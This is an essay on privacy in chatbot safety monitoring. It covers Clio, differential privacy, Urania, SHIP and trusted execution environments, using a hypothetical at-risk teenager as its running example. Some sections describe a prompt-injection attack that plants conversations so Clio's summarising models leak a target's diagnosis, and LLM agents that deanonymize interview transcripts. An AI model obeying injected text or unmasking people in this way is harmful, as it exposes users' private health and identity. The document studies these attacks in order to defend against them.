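### Does it describe the conversations correctly?

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set, on 18 harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers think part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations for the test. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the topics in long conversations that covered several.

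Maya's conversation is of that type. Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, and hers could easily end up under chemistry homework. Summaries that left something out usually kept the most harmful request, but Maya didn't request anything harmful, and she took back what she said. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics, so a count based on clusters could miss many people like her.

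Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by having a model score 5,000 real conversations on the five-point scale. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4.

The scoring model correctly scored 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test descriptions. The researchers had made the private ones by adding invented details, such as names, addresses and finances, to harmless descriptions. These results are good evidence that Clio removes obvious identifiers, but nobody in the test was trying to extract information.

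### Finding abuse and classifier errors

Clio can find abuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe how, in late September 2024, it helped Anthropic uncover a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but a large cluster of near-identical requests from different accounts revealed the network. Clio also led investigators to accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to others reselling access to Claude.

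Anthropic has also used Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers. A model rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, with possible self-harm as an example of a 4. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they differed were more useful for finding errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. They had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. In a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, they flagged only 60% of the conversations.

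A provider could use the same comparison to find that its self-harm classifier keeps flagging homework about suicide prevention. The comparison would work less well for errors that the classifier and the rating model both make, since the two would agree.

The promise that staff see only broad patterns applies only to the research version of Clio. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it removes some privacy protections, including the minimum group sizes and the final audit. Results "can be linked back to individual accounts", according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Anthropic needs that link to remove spammers. A few authorised employees can also read conversations that appear to break the rules. In 2024, Anthropic said that it did not automatically punish accounts based on a cluster.

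Even the safety version of Clio is poor at finding rare dangers. One person planning an attack does not form a cluster, so Clio can't replace a classifier that checks each conversation.

### Outside researchers get access

At first, Anthropic chose what to study with Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) announced that three outside groups had designed their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, but no transcripts. Anthropic could object on grounds such as privacy or accuracy, but could not block a finding for being embarrassing. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people were delegating work that affected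 others or was hard to undo.

Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster description before sharing it. They altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study, to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. The company passed the aggregate results to its safety team when clusters showed people breaking its rules.

The pilot also showed that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can compare the results with the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

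Clusters can also make conversations sound worse than they are. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. The instructions for naming clusters also favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead. A cluster named "express suicidal thoughts during homework help" would be a good reason to investigate, but its size wouldn't reliably show how many users are in danger.

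### Counting with fixed labels

Researchers can write a fixed list of categories in advance and have a model assign them to each message. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, written with the economist David Deming, worked this way. According to the HBS AI Institute, it used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details before models labelled the messages, and nobody on the research team saw what users had written. The researchers reported results only for groups of 100 or more and left out users under 18, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Maya would not have been counted, so a study like this can't show how many teenagers are at risk.

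Fixed labels reveal less than written descriptions. If a model must pick one label from a list of 300, it can produce only 300 different outputs, and none of them contains a name or a diagnosis unless somebody put it on the list. A model that writes its own description could include any detail from the conversation.

Fixed labels, however, miss dangers nobody thought to list. Suppose teenagers start using the name of a video game as a code word for self-harm. A labelling model that didn't recognize the code would count their conversations as gaming, and the total for self-harm might even fall. Clio might produce an odd cluster of gaming conversations about hiding injuries from parents, if enough people were having them. An analyst could then add a label for the code and count it from then on, so the two methods work best together.

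An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct a count of labels with this formula:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example with a million users, the classifier flagged 11,335 people, or 1.1335%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the formula correctly estimates that 0.15% of users are at risk. But if the analyst believed that specificity was 98.9%, the estimate would be about 0.04%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point would leave almost three-quarters of the people at risk out of the estimate. A provider that publishes a count of a rare danger should therefore also say how precisely it knows the error rates.

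### Subtracting one total from another

Totals can reveal something about one person even when each covers a large group. Suppose Maya's school gives pupils chatbot accounts, and the provider sends the school counts for any group of at least 50. In one report, 12 of the 120 pupils in Maya's year were flagged for signs of suicidal thoughts. In another, which covers only the pupils in her year who have been at the school since September, the count is 11 of 119. Anyone who knows that Maya is the only one who joined later can subtract 11 from 12 and learn that she was flagged.

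This is called a differencing attack. Both reports easily met the minimum group size, but that rule didn't prevent the attack because it applies to each total separately. If both totals had been 12, the school would have learned that Maya was not flagged, which is also private.

Rounding does not reliably help. Rounding to the nearest five would protect Maya here, because both totals would become 10. But if the totals were 13 and 12, they would become 15 and 10, and the difference would expose her again. The provider could refuse to release overlapping totals, but it would have to check each new report against every earlier one, and it can't know what other information the school has.

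A single report can have the same problem. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the company leaves out the high-frustration category because it is too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. It also considers comparisons between studies a poor way to identify anyone, because each study draws a new random sample from a different period. This is a good defence for a study of Claude's users in general, but random sampling can't hide individual pupils when a school wants to know about a group of 120.

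### An attack on Clio's summaries

The written descriptions in *Clio* carry a different risk, because someone might trick the models into including what they should leave out. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of the system. They had a language model write 100 artificial conversations, each giving a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They then mixed each one with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and tried to extract the disease.

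The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend or colleague might. The attacker also has a list of possible diseases, knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size, and can read the published descriptions.

The attacker opens accounts and plants conversations that resemble the target's. If Clio groups these with the target's, the cluster passes the minimum size even though it contains only one real person. The planted text also includes instructions for Clio's models to repeat private details, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker then looks for the disease in the published description with a text search or another language model.

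A model given only the age, gender and symptom, without Clio's output, guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The attack was more accurate with all four model families the researchers used to run their copy of Clio.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Success with a text search | Success with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 34% | 39% |
| Llama (Meta) | 37% | 42% |
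| Gemma (Google) | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 71% | 81% |

Anthropic had written Clio's instructions for Claude, which may be why Claude protected the conversations best.

The 39% figure includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker guesses when the descriptions reveal nothing. In a stricter version of the text search, the attacker answered only after finding the disease in a description. With Claude, the attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. The risk to those 17 people is worse than the 39% suggests, because the attacker would know that the answer was reliable.

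In a later test, the attacker knew five of the target's symptoms and extracted the disease from 163 clusters across the four model families. Clio's automated audit flagged none of these clusters and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that the ages, genders and symptoms were common. These scores were defensible on the scale it used, because a stranger could not have identified the target. But the attacker already knew who the target was and lacked only the diagnosis.

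### How realistic is the attack?

The attack gets harder as the number of conversations grows. With Claude and five known symptoms, the strict version extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even at the largest size, its few answers were all correct.

Sampling adds another obstacle. If a study used one in every 400 conversations, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, which an automated network might manage. But each of the target's conversations would still have only a one in 400 chance of being included. Someone who discussed their illness every day would be easier to expose, because more of their conversations could be sampled.

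The experiment has other limits. The target conversations were artificial and stated the relevant facts plainly, while real ones may be vaguer. Anthropic had retired one of Clio's original models, so the researchers used a newer one. The experiment also left out the employees who now read cluster descriptions before release, although the researchers designed a disguised version of the attack that might fool them.

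When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its August 2026 account of the privacy risks, the company calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It points out that it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to attack or what question to target.

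Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from the three outside studies. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could not identify any user. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The exercise is useful evidence about what someone can learn from the published data, but it didn't test whether an attack using planted conversations would work.

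Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's plan in time to plant conversations. Anthropic considered a dishonest researcher and an outsider who plants conversations, but not the two working together. That case seems worth addressing as more researchers get access.

Anthropic is probably right that few people would bother to try the attack on a study of 250,000 conversations drawn from all of Claude's users. The attack is a greater concern for a school or clinic that wants summaries about its own users. It might have only a thousand conversations, would probably include them all, and would share the results with people who know the users personally.

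Fixed labels would stop an attacker from extracting a written diagnosis, but the attacker could still pad a group with accounts they control. If a provider reports only on groups of at least 100, someone with 99 accounts can add one real person and subtract the 99 from the total to isolate that person. Annamalai and colleagues outlined this kind of attack on OpenAI's system but did not carry it out. They also tested Urania, a system like Clio that uses differential privacy. It resisted the attack they did run better than Clio did, but its summaries are less useful.

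### Removing names from transcripts

Some organisations release the conversations themselves, with identifying details removed. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals had told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Li used a language model with web search to match six of them to particular publications. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

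Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may well have expected more protection, since the script for one group of interviews included an assurance that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic says it may share responses from interviews completed after March 23, 2026, with selected outside researchers or journalists, subject to participants' choices.

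In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. They could not confirm these matches because the published data doesn't include the participants' names. To measure accuracy, they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had public web pages. The five best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases.

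Masking names did little to stop the systems from identifying interviewees. Wen and Li masked names in 143 of the interviews where at least one system had identified the person, and at least one system still succeeded on 85% of these. A job, a project and a few dates were often enough. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it also made the interviews less accurate as a record. Blocking web searches would not be enough either, since three models identified 15% to 28% of the full set from what they had learned in training.

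These figures overstate the risk for most chatbot users, because everyone in the artificial set had a public profile. On average, the systems confidently identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share film credits with many colleagues. Mistakes can also do harm, because when the right person appeared in the search results but the system chose someone else, it usually named a real but unconnected person.

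Maya is 15 and has published nothing, so a stranger with a search engine probably would not find her. But if her classmates read her conversation with the names removed, they might recognise her from the chemistry homework and the quarrel with her closest friend.

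## What does differential privacy guarantee, and can it cover a warning about one person?

Minimum group sizes and masked names fail when a reader already knows something about the person, as Maya's school and classmates do. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a published result can reveal about one person, whatever else the reader knows, by adding a measured amount of randomness.

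### The definition

Imagine two databases that are identical except that one includes Maya's data and the other doesn't. Researchers call these neighbouring databases. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as one that produces a monthly count. M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases D and D′ and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

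Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. The formula means that adding or removing Maya's data can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A result can become at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and 148 times as likely when ε is 5, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

This version is called pure differential privacy. Many systems use a looser one that adds a tiny number, delta (δ), to the right-hand side.

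Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that the definition is equivalent to a limit on how well someone can guess from the published result whether it includes Maya's data. The guesser can't have both a low rate of false alarms and a low rate of misses. With an epsilon of 1, a guesser who says "yes" in 5% of cases where her data is absent can say "yes" in at most 13.6% of cases where it is present. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) also treats privacy as good when an adversary makes many errors.

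Differential privacy does not prevent every inference a reader might make about Maya. If a report showed that most of her year had signs of suicidal thoughts, readers might suspect that she did too, even if the provider had left her data out. Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, explain that differential privacy does not count learning about a population as a violation, as long as the analysis reveals little about any individual in it.

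### Adding noise to a count

Suppose a provider has flagged 1,500 users for signs of suicidal thoughts this month and wants to publish that number with an epsilon of 1. It first works out the count's "sensitivity", which is the most that one person's data could change the count. Here that is one. The sensitivity of a classifier is a different measure, the share of dangerous cases it flags.

The provider then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. The distribution's scale sets how widely the numbers spread. It equals the count's sensitivity divided by epsilon, so here it is 1. The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of two, or about 1.4. The provider might publish 1,501 or 1,498.

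With a scale of 1, the noise has probability density ½ × e^(−|x|) at x, so moving x by one changes the density by a factor of at most e. Changing the true count from 1,499 to 1,500 therefore changes the likelihood of any published figure by a factor of at most e, as an epsilon of 1 requires.

The noise changes the count by at most three 95% of the time, which is an error of no more than 0.2% in a count of 1,500. Slightly misjudging the classifier's specificity distorts the estimate far more, as it did in the earlier example.

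In a town with three flagged users, the noise is just as large, so the published figure could easily be anything from zero to six. The health department couldn't tell from it whether the town had a problem. This is unavoidable, because a figure that reliably distinguished three flagged users from two would also reveal whether the third person was flagged.

The same noise would have protected Maya when her school subtracted one count from the other. The true counts were 12 with her and 11 without her, but the school would have seen two noisy counts whose difference has a standard deviation of 2. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the provider had flagged Maya could have raised that estimate to 23% at most.

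### Fifty-two weeks of reports

If a provider publishes a new count every week and the same people are flagged each time, a reader can average the 52 figures from a year. This reduces the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is enough to tell 1,500 from 1,499.

The simplest way to account for repeated releases is to add up their epsilons. Fifty-two weekly counts, each with an epsilon of 1, have a total epsilon of 52, and e^52 is a 23-digit number, so the guarantee is worthless. To keep the year's total at 1, the provider must give each count an epsilon of 1/52, which requires 52 times as much noise.

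| What the provider publishes | Epsilon for each count | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of 1,500 users | 1 | 1.4 | 1,497 to 1,503 |
| One count of 3 users | 1 | 1.4 | 0 to 6 |
| Weekly counts of 1,500 users for a year | 1/52 | 74 | 1,344 to 1,656 |
| Weekly counts of 3 users for a year | 1/52 | 74 | −153 to 159 |

This much noise leaves the national figures useful but not the town's. Allowing a delta of one in a million would help a little, reducing the standard deviation from 74 to about 56 under a formula that Kairouz and colleagues quote from earlier work. They also proved exactly how much privacy repeated releases can lose in the worst case.

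The provider could avoid most of the problem by counting each user only in the first week it flags them. Each person could then affect only one of the 52 weekly counts, so the total epsilon for the year would be 1 with the original small amount of noise. The provider could also publish counts for hundreds of towns without weakening the privacy guarantee if it assigned each user to one town. But a count of newly flagged users wouldn't show how many people were still in danger.

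### One conversation or one user

The guarantee also depends on whether neighbouring databases differ by one user or by one conversation. Suppose the provider counts flagged conversations, and four of Maya's were flagged because she hinted at suicide. If the noise gives each conversation an epsilon of 1, Maya's own epsilon is 4, and her conversations could make a result up to 55 times as likely as it would be without them. To give each user an epsilon of 1, the provider could count at most four conversations per person and add four times as much noise.

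A company's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the company gives the epsilon, the period the guarantee covers, and whether it protects a user or a single conversation. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used the method successfully, but that a lack of standards can make it harder to adopt. In March 2025, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge such claims.

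### Urania

Written summaries like Clio's are harder to protect than counts, and Clio relies on language models to leave out private details. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research system whose privacy guarantee holds even if the models don't work as intended.

Urania begins much as Clio does, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. It then groups the embeddings with a differentially private version of k-means, which adds noise so that any one conversation has little effect on the cluster centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.

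Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that fall below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword appears, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Maya's conversation could change at most five of these counts, each by one.

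Finally, a language model writes a short title and a two-sentence description from the keywords alone. It has no access to the conversations, so it can't repeat what Maya wrote. This step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because a differentially private result stays private whatever anyone does with it afterwards.

The keyword list could itself reveal private information, for example if it included the name of Maya's school. Urania can build the list from public conversations, or privately by keeping only words whose noisy counts are high enough. The noise occasionally makes an empty cluster look large enough to publish. Urania gives these clusters random keywords, so a few of its topics may not describe any actual conversations.

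### How much detail Urania loses

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries, and had a language model choose which system's summary better described a conversation. The total epsilons below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

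| Liu and colleagues' label | Total epsilon | Topic overlap with the copy of Clio | Model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, the overlap was 91%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Even at the "high privacy" setting, one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

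Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but topic overlap fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering drops certain kinds of conversation first, but they couldn't tell which kinds. This is a serious problem for a safety report because unusual dangers may well be among the first to disappear.

The model's preference for Urania is not very reassuring. When a model rated the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. One user had asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The copy of Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that people might notice this loss of detail more than the model did.

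Another test measured whether someone could tell from the summaries that a set of 100 artificial conversations included a particular one about health. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. The attack was simple and the difference small, so the result is weak evidence of how either system would resist a determined attacker. Urania's epsilon in this test was 21, which is too high for the mathematical guarantee to offer much protection.

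Urania protects one conversation, not one user. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of everything a user has written as an open problem.

### SHIP

A safety team can't use Urania's broad topics to find out how often the chatbot offers a hotline to teenagers who hint at suicide. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the analysts' questions instead. Most of the *SHIP* team work at Google Research, and one of them, Peter Kairouz, also worked on Urania and the attack on Clio.

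A language model reads the questions and works out what to record about each conversation. For the hotline question, this might be the type of distress and the chatbot's response. SHIP then creates categories for each, with up to three levels, such as distress, then suicidal thoughts, then indirect hints.

SHIP finds categories in two ways. A model first proposes them from the conversations, and SHIP keeps those whose noisy counts are high enough. Another model then uses general knowledge and a description of the data to suggest categories that the noise may have hidden. SHIP sorts the conversations into the combined set and puts whatever doesn't fit under "other".

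In the last step, SHIP measures how often categories occur, separately and together, adds noise to these measurements, and generates a table of artificial conversations that roughly matches the noisy measurements. Analysts can ask this table as many questions as they like without further loss of privacy, because the table is already differentially private and they don't go back to the real conversations. Urania's clusters, by contrast, don't directly show how two features combine, such as the type of distress and the chatbot's response.

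Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on WildChat, the public collection of real conversations, and SynChat, an artificial set with known answers. For each set, a language model answered 300 factual questions using only what each system had published. Flat-Open and Flat-Close are simpler methods with one level of categories. Flat-Open finds its categories in the data, and Flat-Close has a model write them in advance.

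| Method | WildChat, epsilon 1 | WildChat, epsilon 10 | SynChat, epsilon 1 | SynChat, epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63% | 59% | 71% | 67% |
| Flat-Open | 45% | 45% | 26% | 32% |
| Flat-Close | 35% | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| Urania | 6% | 7% | 3% | 23% |

SHIP answered far more questions correctly than the other methods, even with an epsilon of 1. It did slightly worse with an epsilon of 10, which adds less noise, so its errors probably came more from chance and its choice of categories than from the privacy protection. On broader questions about WildChat with an epsilon of 1, SHIP captured 86% of the findings in a reference report, compared with 6% for Urania.

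Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours SHIP, because Urania is meant for exploring data without fixed questions. They also point out that SHIP and the reference answers both used three levels of categories, which may have helped SHIP by an amount they did not measure. Like Urania, SHIP protects a single record, which in these tests was a conversation.

SHIP also handles long sequences badly. In one artificial conversation, the user moved from programming to finance, chemistry, a lawsuit and history, but SHIP recorded only programming. It did recover a sequence of three topics, so it might record Maya's move from chemistry to suicide and back.

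Rare dangers are a bigger problem. A category suggested by the second model is kept only if its noisy count reaches ten. Since the test used a 2% sample of WildChat, the category would have to appear in roughly 500 conversations in the full collection. SHIP could therefore help a provider study common forms of distress, but a new code word used by 50 teenagers would probably be counted under "other".

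### Why an accurate alert needs a large epsilon

The definition of differential privacy prevents a provider from giving Maya the same protection while still warning her mother, if the guarantee is strong.

Consider two databases that differ only in what Maya wrote. In one she told the chatbot about a serious danger, and in the other she only did her chemistry homework. Let b be the hit rate, the probability that the provider sends an alert about her when the danger is present. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the probability that it sends one when there is no danger. An alert about Maya is one of the possible results in the definition, so pure differential privacy requires:

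b ≤ e^ε × a

Dividing both sides by a and taking the natural logarithm gives:

ε ≥ ln(b/a)

If a classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alert is 90 times as likely when Maya is in danger as when she isn't. That ratio makes the alert worth sending, but differential privacy limits the ratio to e^epsilon, so the classifier needs an epsilon of at least ln(90), or about 4.5.

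If the provider sets epsilon to 1 and keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, its hit rate can't exceed about 2.7%. In the earlier example of a million users, it would warn about no more than 41 of the 1,500 people at risk and would send 9,985 false alerts.

The provider could catch more people by accepting more false alarms, but differential privacy also limits how much a person's risk can change the chance of no alert. The chance of no alert for someone not at risk (1 − a) can be at most e^ε times the chance for someone at risk (1 − b). To catch 90% of the people at risk with an epsilon of 1, the provider would have to send false alerts for at least 73% of everyone else.

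The designs compared earlier show how better alerts require weaker privacy.

| Design | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest possible epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90% | 1% | 4.5 |
| Higher threshold alone | 60% | 0.1% | 6.4 |
| Classifier and reviewer | 81% | 0.05% | 7.4 |
| Higher threshold and reviewer | 54% | 0.005% | 9.3 |

These are minimums. An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so some messages are certain to trigger an alert while others never can. No finite epsilon allows that. Adding a delta hardly helps, because it raises the maximum hit rate only by delta, which designers usually set below one divided by the number of people in the database. With a million users, that would add less than 0.0001 percentage points.

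Having more users doesn't help either. An error of three from the added noise matters little in a count of 1,500, but an alert about Maya is about one person no matter how many users there are.

Strong differential privacy is therefore well suited to reports about populations, but it can't by itself support accurate alerts about individuals. A provider could still use it when training the classifier that triggers alerts, so that an alert about Maya reveals little about the users whose conversations were in the training data. Maya would need other protection, such as strict limits on who gets the alert and what it contains.

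### The same limit in aid and lending

Kohli and Blumenstock found the same conflict in decisions about who should receive money. In 2020, Togo's government used mobile phone records to predict who was poor enough for emergency payments. The researchers simulated the programme with the records protected by differential privacy or by k-anonymity, which makes each person's record identical to several others. Accuracy fell by 4.7% to 9.7%, which would have wrongly excluded another 115,000 to 240,000 poor people. In a similar test with a Nigerian lender, the accuracy of credit scores fell by about 16%.

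They also proved that accurate decisions about individuals are impossible under ordinary differential privacy when epsilon and delta are small. Pure differential privacy needs an epsilon of at least 4.6 to have a 99% chance of leaving a person's eligibility unchanged.

Their alternative, targeted differential privacy, hides small differences between people but lets large ones show. At one setting in Togo, using it wrongly excluded only about 2,000 more people than using the unprotected records. But it scored only 0.07 out of 1 for preventing someone from distinguishing likely and unlikely values in a person's data, compared with 0.84 for ordinary differential privacy.

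This idea has some appeal for alerts because a system could hide the difference between two conversations about suicide while revealing the difference between either of them and chemistry homework. However, the size of a difference depends on how far apart two records are as lists of numbers, not on how private the person considers it. A conversation about liking girls might be far from one about an exam, so the system could reveal the fact Maya most wanted to hide.

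### Protecting everyone except the targets

Another approach gives up the guarantee for the people a search is meant to find and keeps it for everyone else. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, and protected people. The searcher doesn't know which group a person belongs to, but can find out by investigating them, which takes resources.

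The private data here are people's contacts. Investigators often start with a known target and check that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets they find. Even if they name only real targets, they may expose private information about someone innocent. In an example from Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, a patient with a rare, stigmatised disease has consulted a small-town doctor and an uncle who specialises in the disease. If the police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease, neighbours may guess that the patient links them, and so has the disease.

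The algorithm adds noise only where this can happen. It searches without noise among directly connected targets, because it can get from one to the next without using a protected person's contacts. Once it has found everyone in that group, it looks for another. It scores each remaining person by how closely they are connected to the known targets, for example by counting shared contacts, and adds Laplace noise to the scores. It then investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a new target, and publishes only confirmed targets.

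The privacy loss grows with the number of separate groups the algorithm finds, not with the number of people it investigates. If it finds k groups, the total epsilon for protected people is (k − 1) × ε, since the first group requires no noise.

Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks of film actors and scientific co-authors, with artificially chosen targets. They report detailed results for a network of about 236,000 actors. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search, and one protected person's contacts made no result more than about 1.17 times as likely. This factor stayed below 2 in every case they describe. The private search fell further behind when the targets formed several medium-sized groups, and both searches found few targets when all the groups were small.

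In a chatbot system, the targets would be users in real danger, and an investigation would be a reviewer reading a conversation. The guarantee would cover what an outsider learns from the final list of warnings, but not what the reviewer learns. An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), mentions an extreme case in which a searcher could investigate the entire population and publish only the real targets. Protected people would have a perfect epsilon of zero, even though the searcher had investigated all of them. Kearns and colleagues call this kind of privacy loss "intrusion" and acknowledge that their method can require more of it to reveal less to outsiders.

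The guarantee also holds only if investigations are never wrong. It would fail for all 499 people whom reviewers wrongly confirmed in the earlier example. The method treats whether someone is a target as a fixed fact, separate from their private data, but a chatbot user counts as being in danger because of what they wrote, which is the private data. Kearns and colleagues leave that case as an open question.

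In *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm*, Lin (2016) welcomes the work because it makes the trade-off between privacy and effective searching explicit, while stressing that protected people still lose some privacy. But someone must first decide who the targets are, and the mathematics does not limit that decision. A government could target dissidents, or a school could target gay pupils, and the algorithm would still satisfy its guarantee for everyone else.

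Kearns and colleagues justify the division by saying that few people would defend a terrorist's right to privacy. That argument might extend to someone planning an attack, but Maya has done nothing wrong. The case for warning her mother has to rest on Maya's own safety, which would justify telling her mother about the danger but not giving up the rest of Maya's privacy.

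## Can conversations be checked without the provider reading them?

Differential privacy limits what other people can learn from a published result, but the provider still has Maya's words on its servers while calculating it. A safety classifier could check those words without the provider reading them if it ran on Maya's phone, inside a trusted execution environment (a sealed part of a processor in a data centre), or under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it can't read.

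Keeping the classifier private achieves little if the chatbot isn't private too. When Maya texts a friend through an end-to-end encrypted app, only their two phones have the keys. But the provider's computers are at the other end when she writes to a chatbot, and they have to process her message to answer it.

| | On the user's device | Trusted execution environment | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
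| Who holds the keys | The text stays on the phone, so the check needs none | The user's device and the sealed processor | The user's device |
| What leaves the protected area | Nothing, or an alert | Encrypted replies, and an alert if the program sends one | Encrypted numbers that represent the text |
| What users must trust | The phone's software and its updates | The chip maker, the program and the hardware's physical security | The encryption, the device that prepares the text, and the server to calculate honestly |
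| Main cost | A smaller, probably less accurate classifier | Usually a small slowdown | Very slow except for simple calculations |

### On the phone

The provider could include a classifier in its app. Maya's phone would score her messages and could show her a helpline number or alert her mother, without sending the text anywhere for the check.

A phone has much less memory and computing power than a data centre, so the classifier would have to be small. It would probably do worst on conversations like Maya's, where the danger depends on context. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 computer security specialists, describes other disadvantages. Software on one phone can't compare activity across many accounts, which is how spam filters improve. Someone could also extract the classifier and work out how to avoid it.

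### Inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Before Maya's app sends anything, it requests proof of which program the chip is running. The chip returns a fingerprint of the program, signed with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a published program that outsiders have inspected. This check is called remote attestation. If the check succeeds, the app and the program agree on an encryption key, and the app sends Maya's message encrypted with that key.

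The chatbot and a large safety classifier can both run inside, so this design loses little accuracy. It also loses little speed. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

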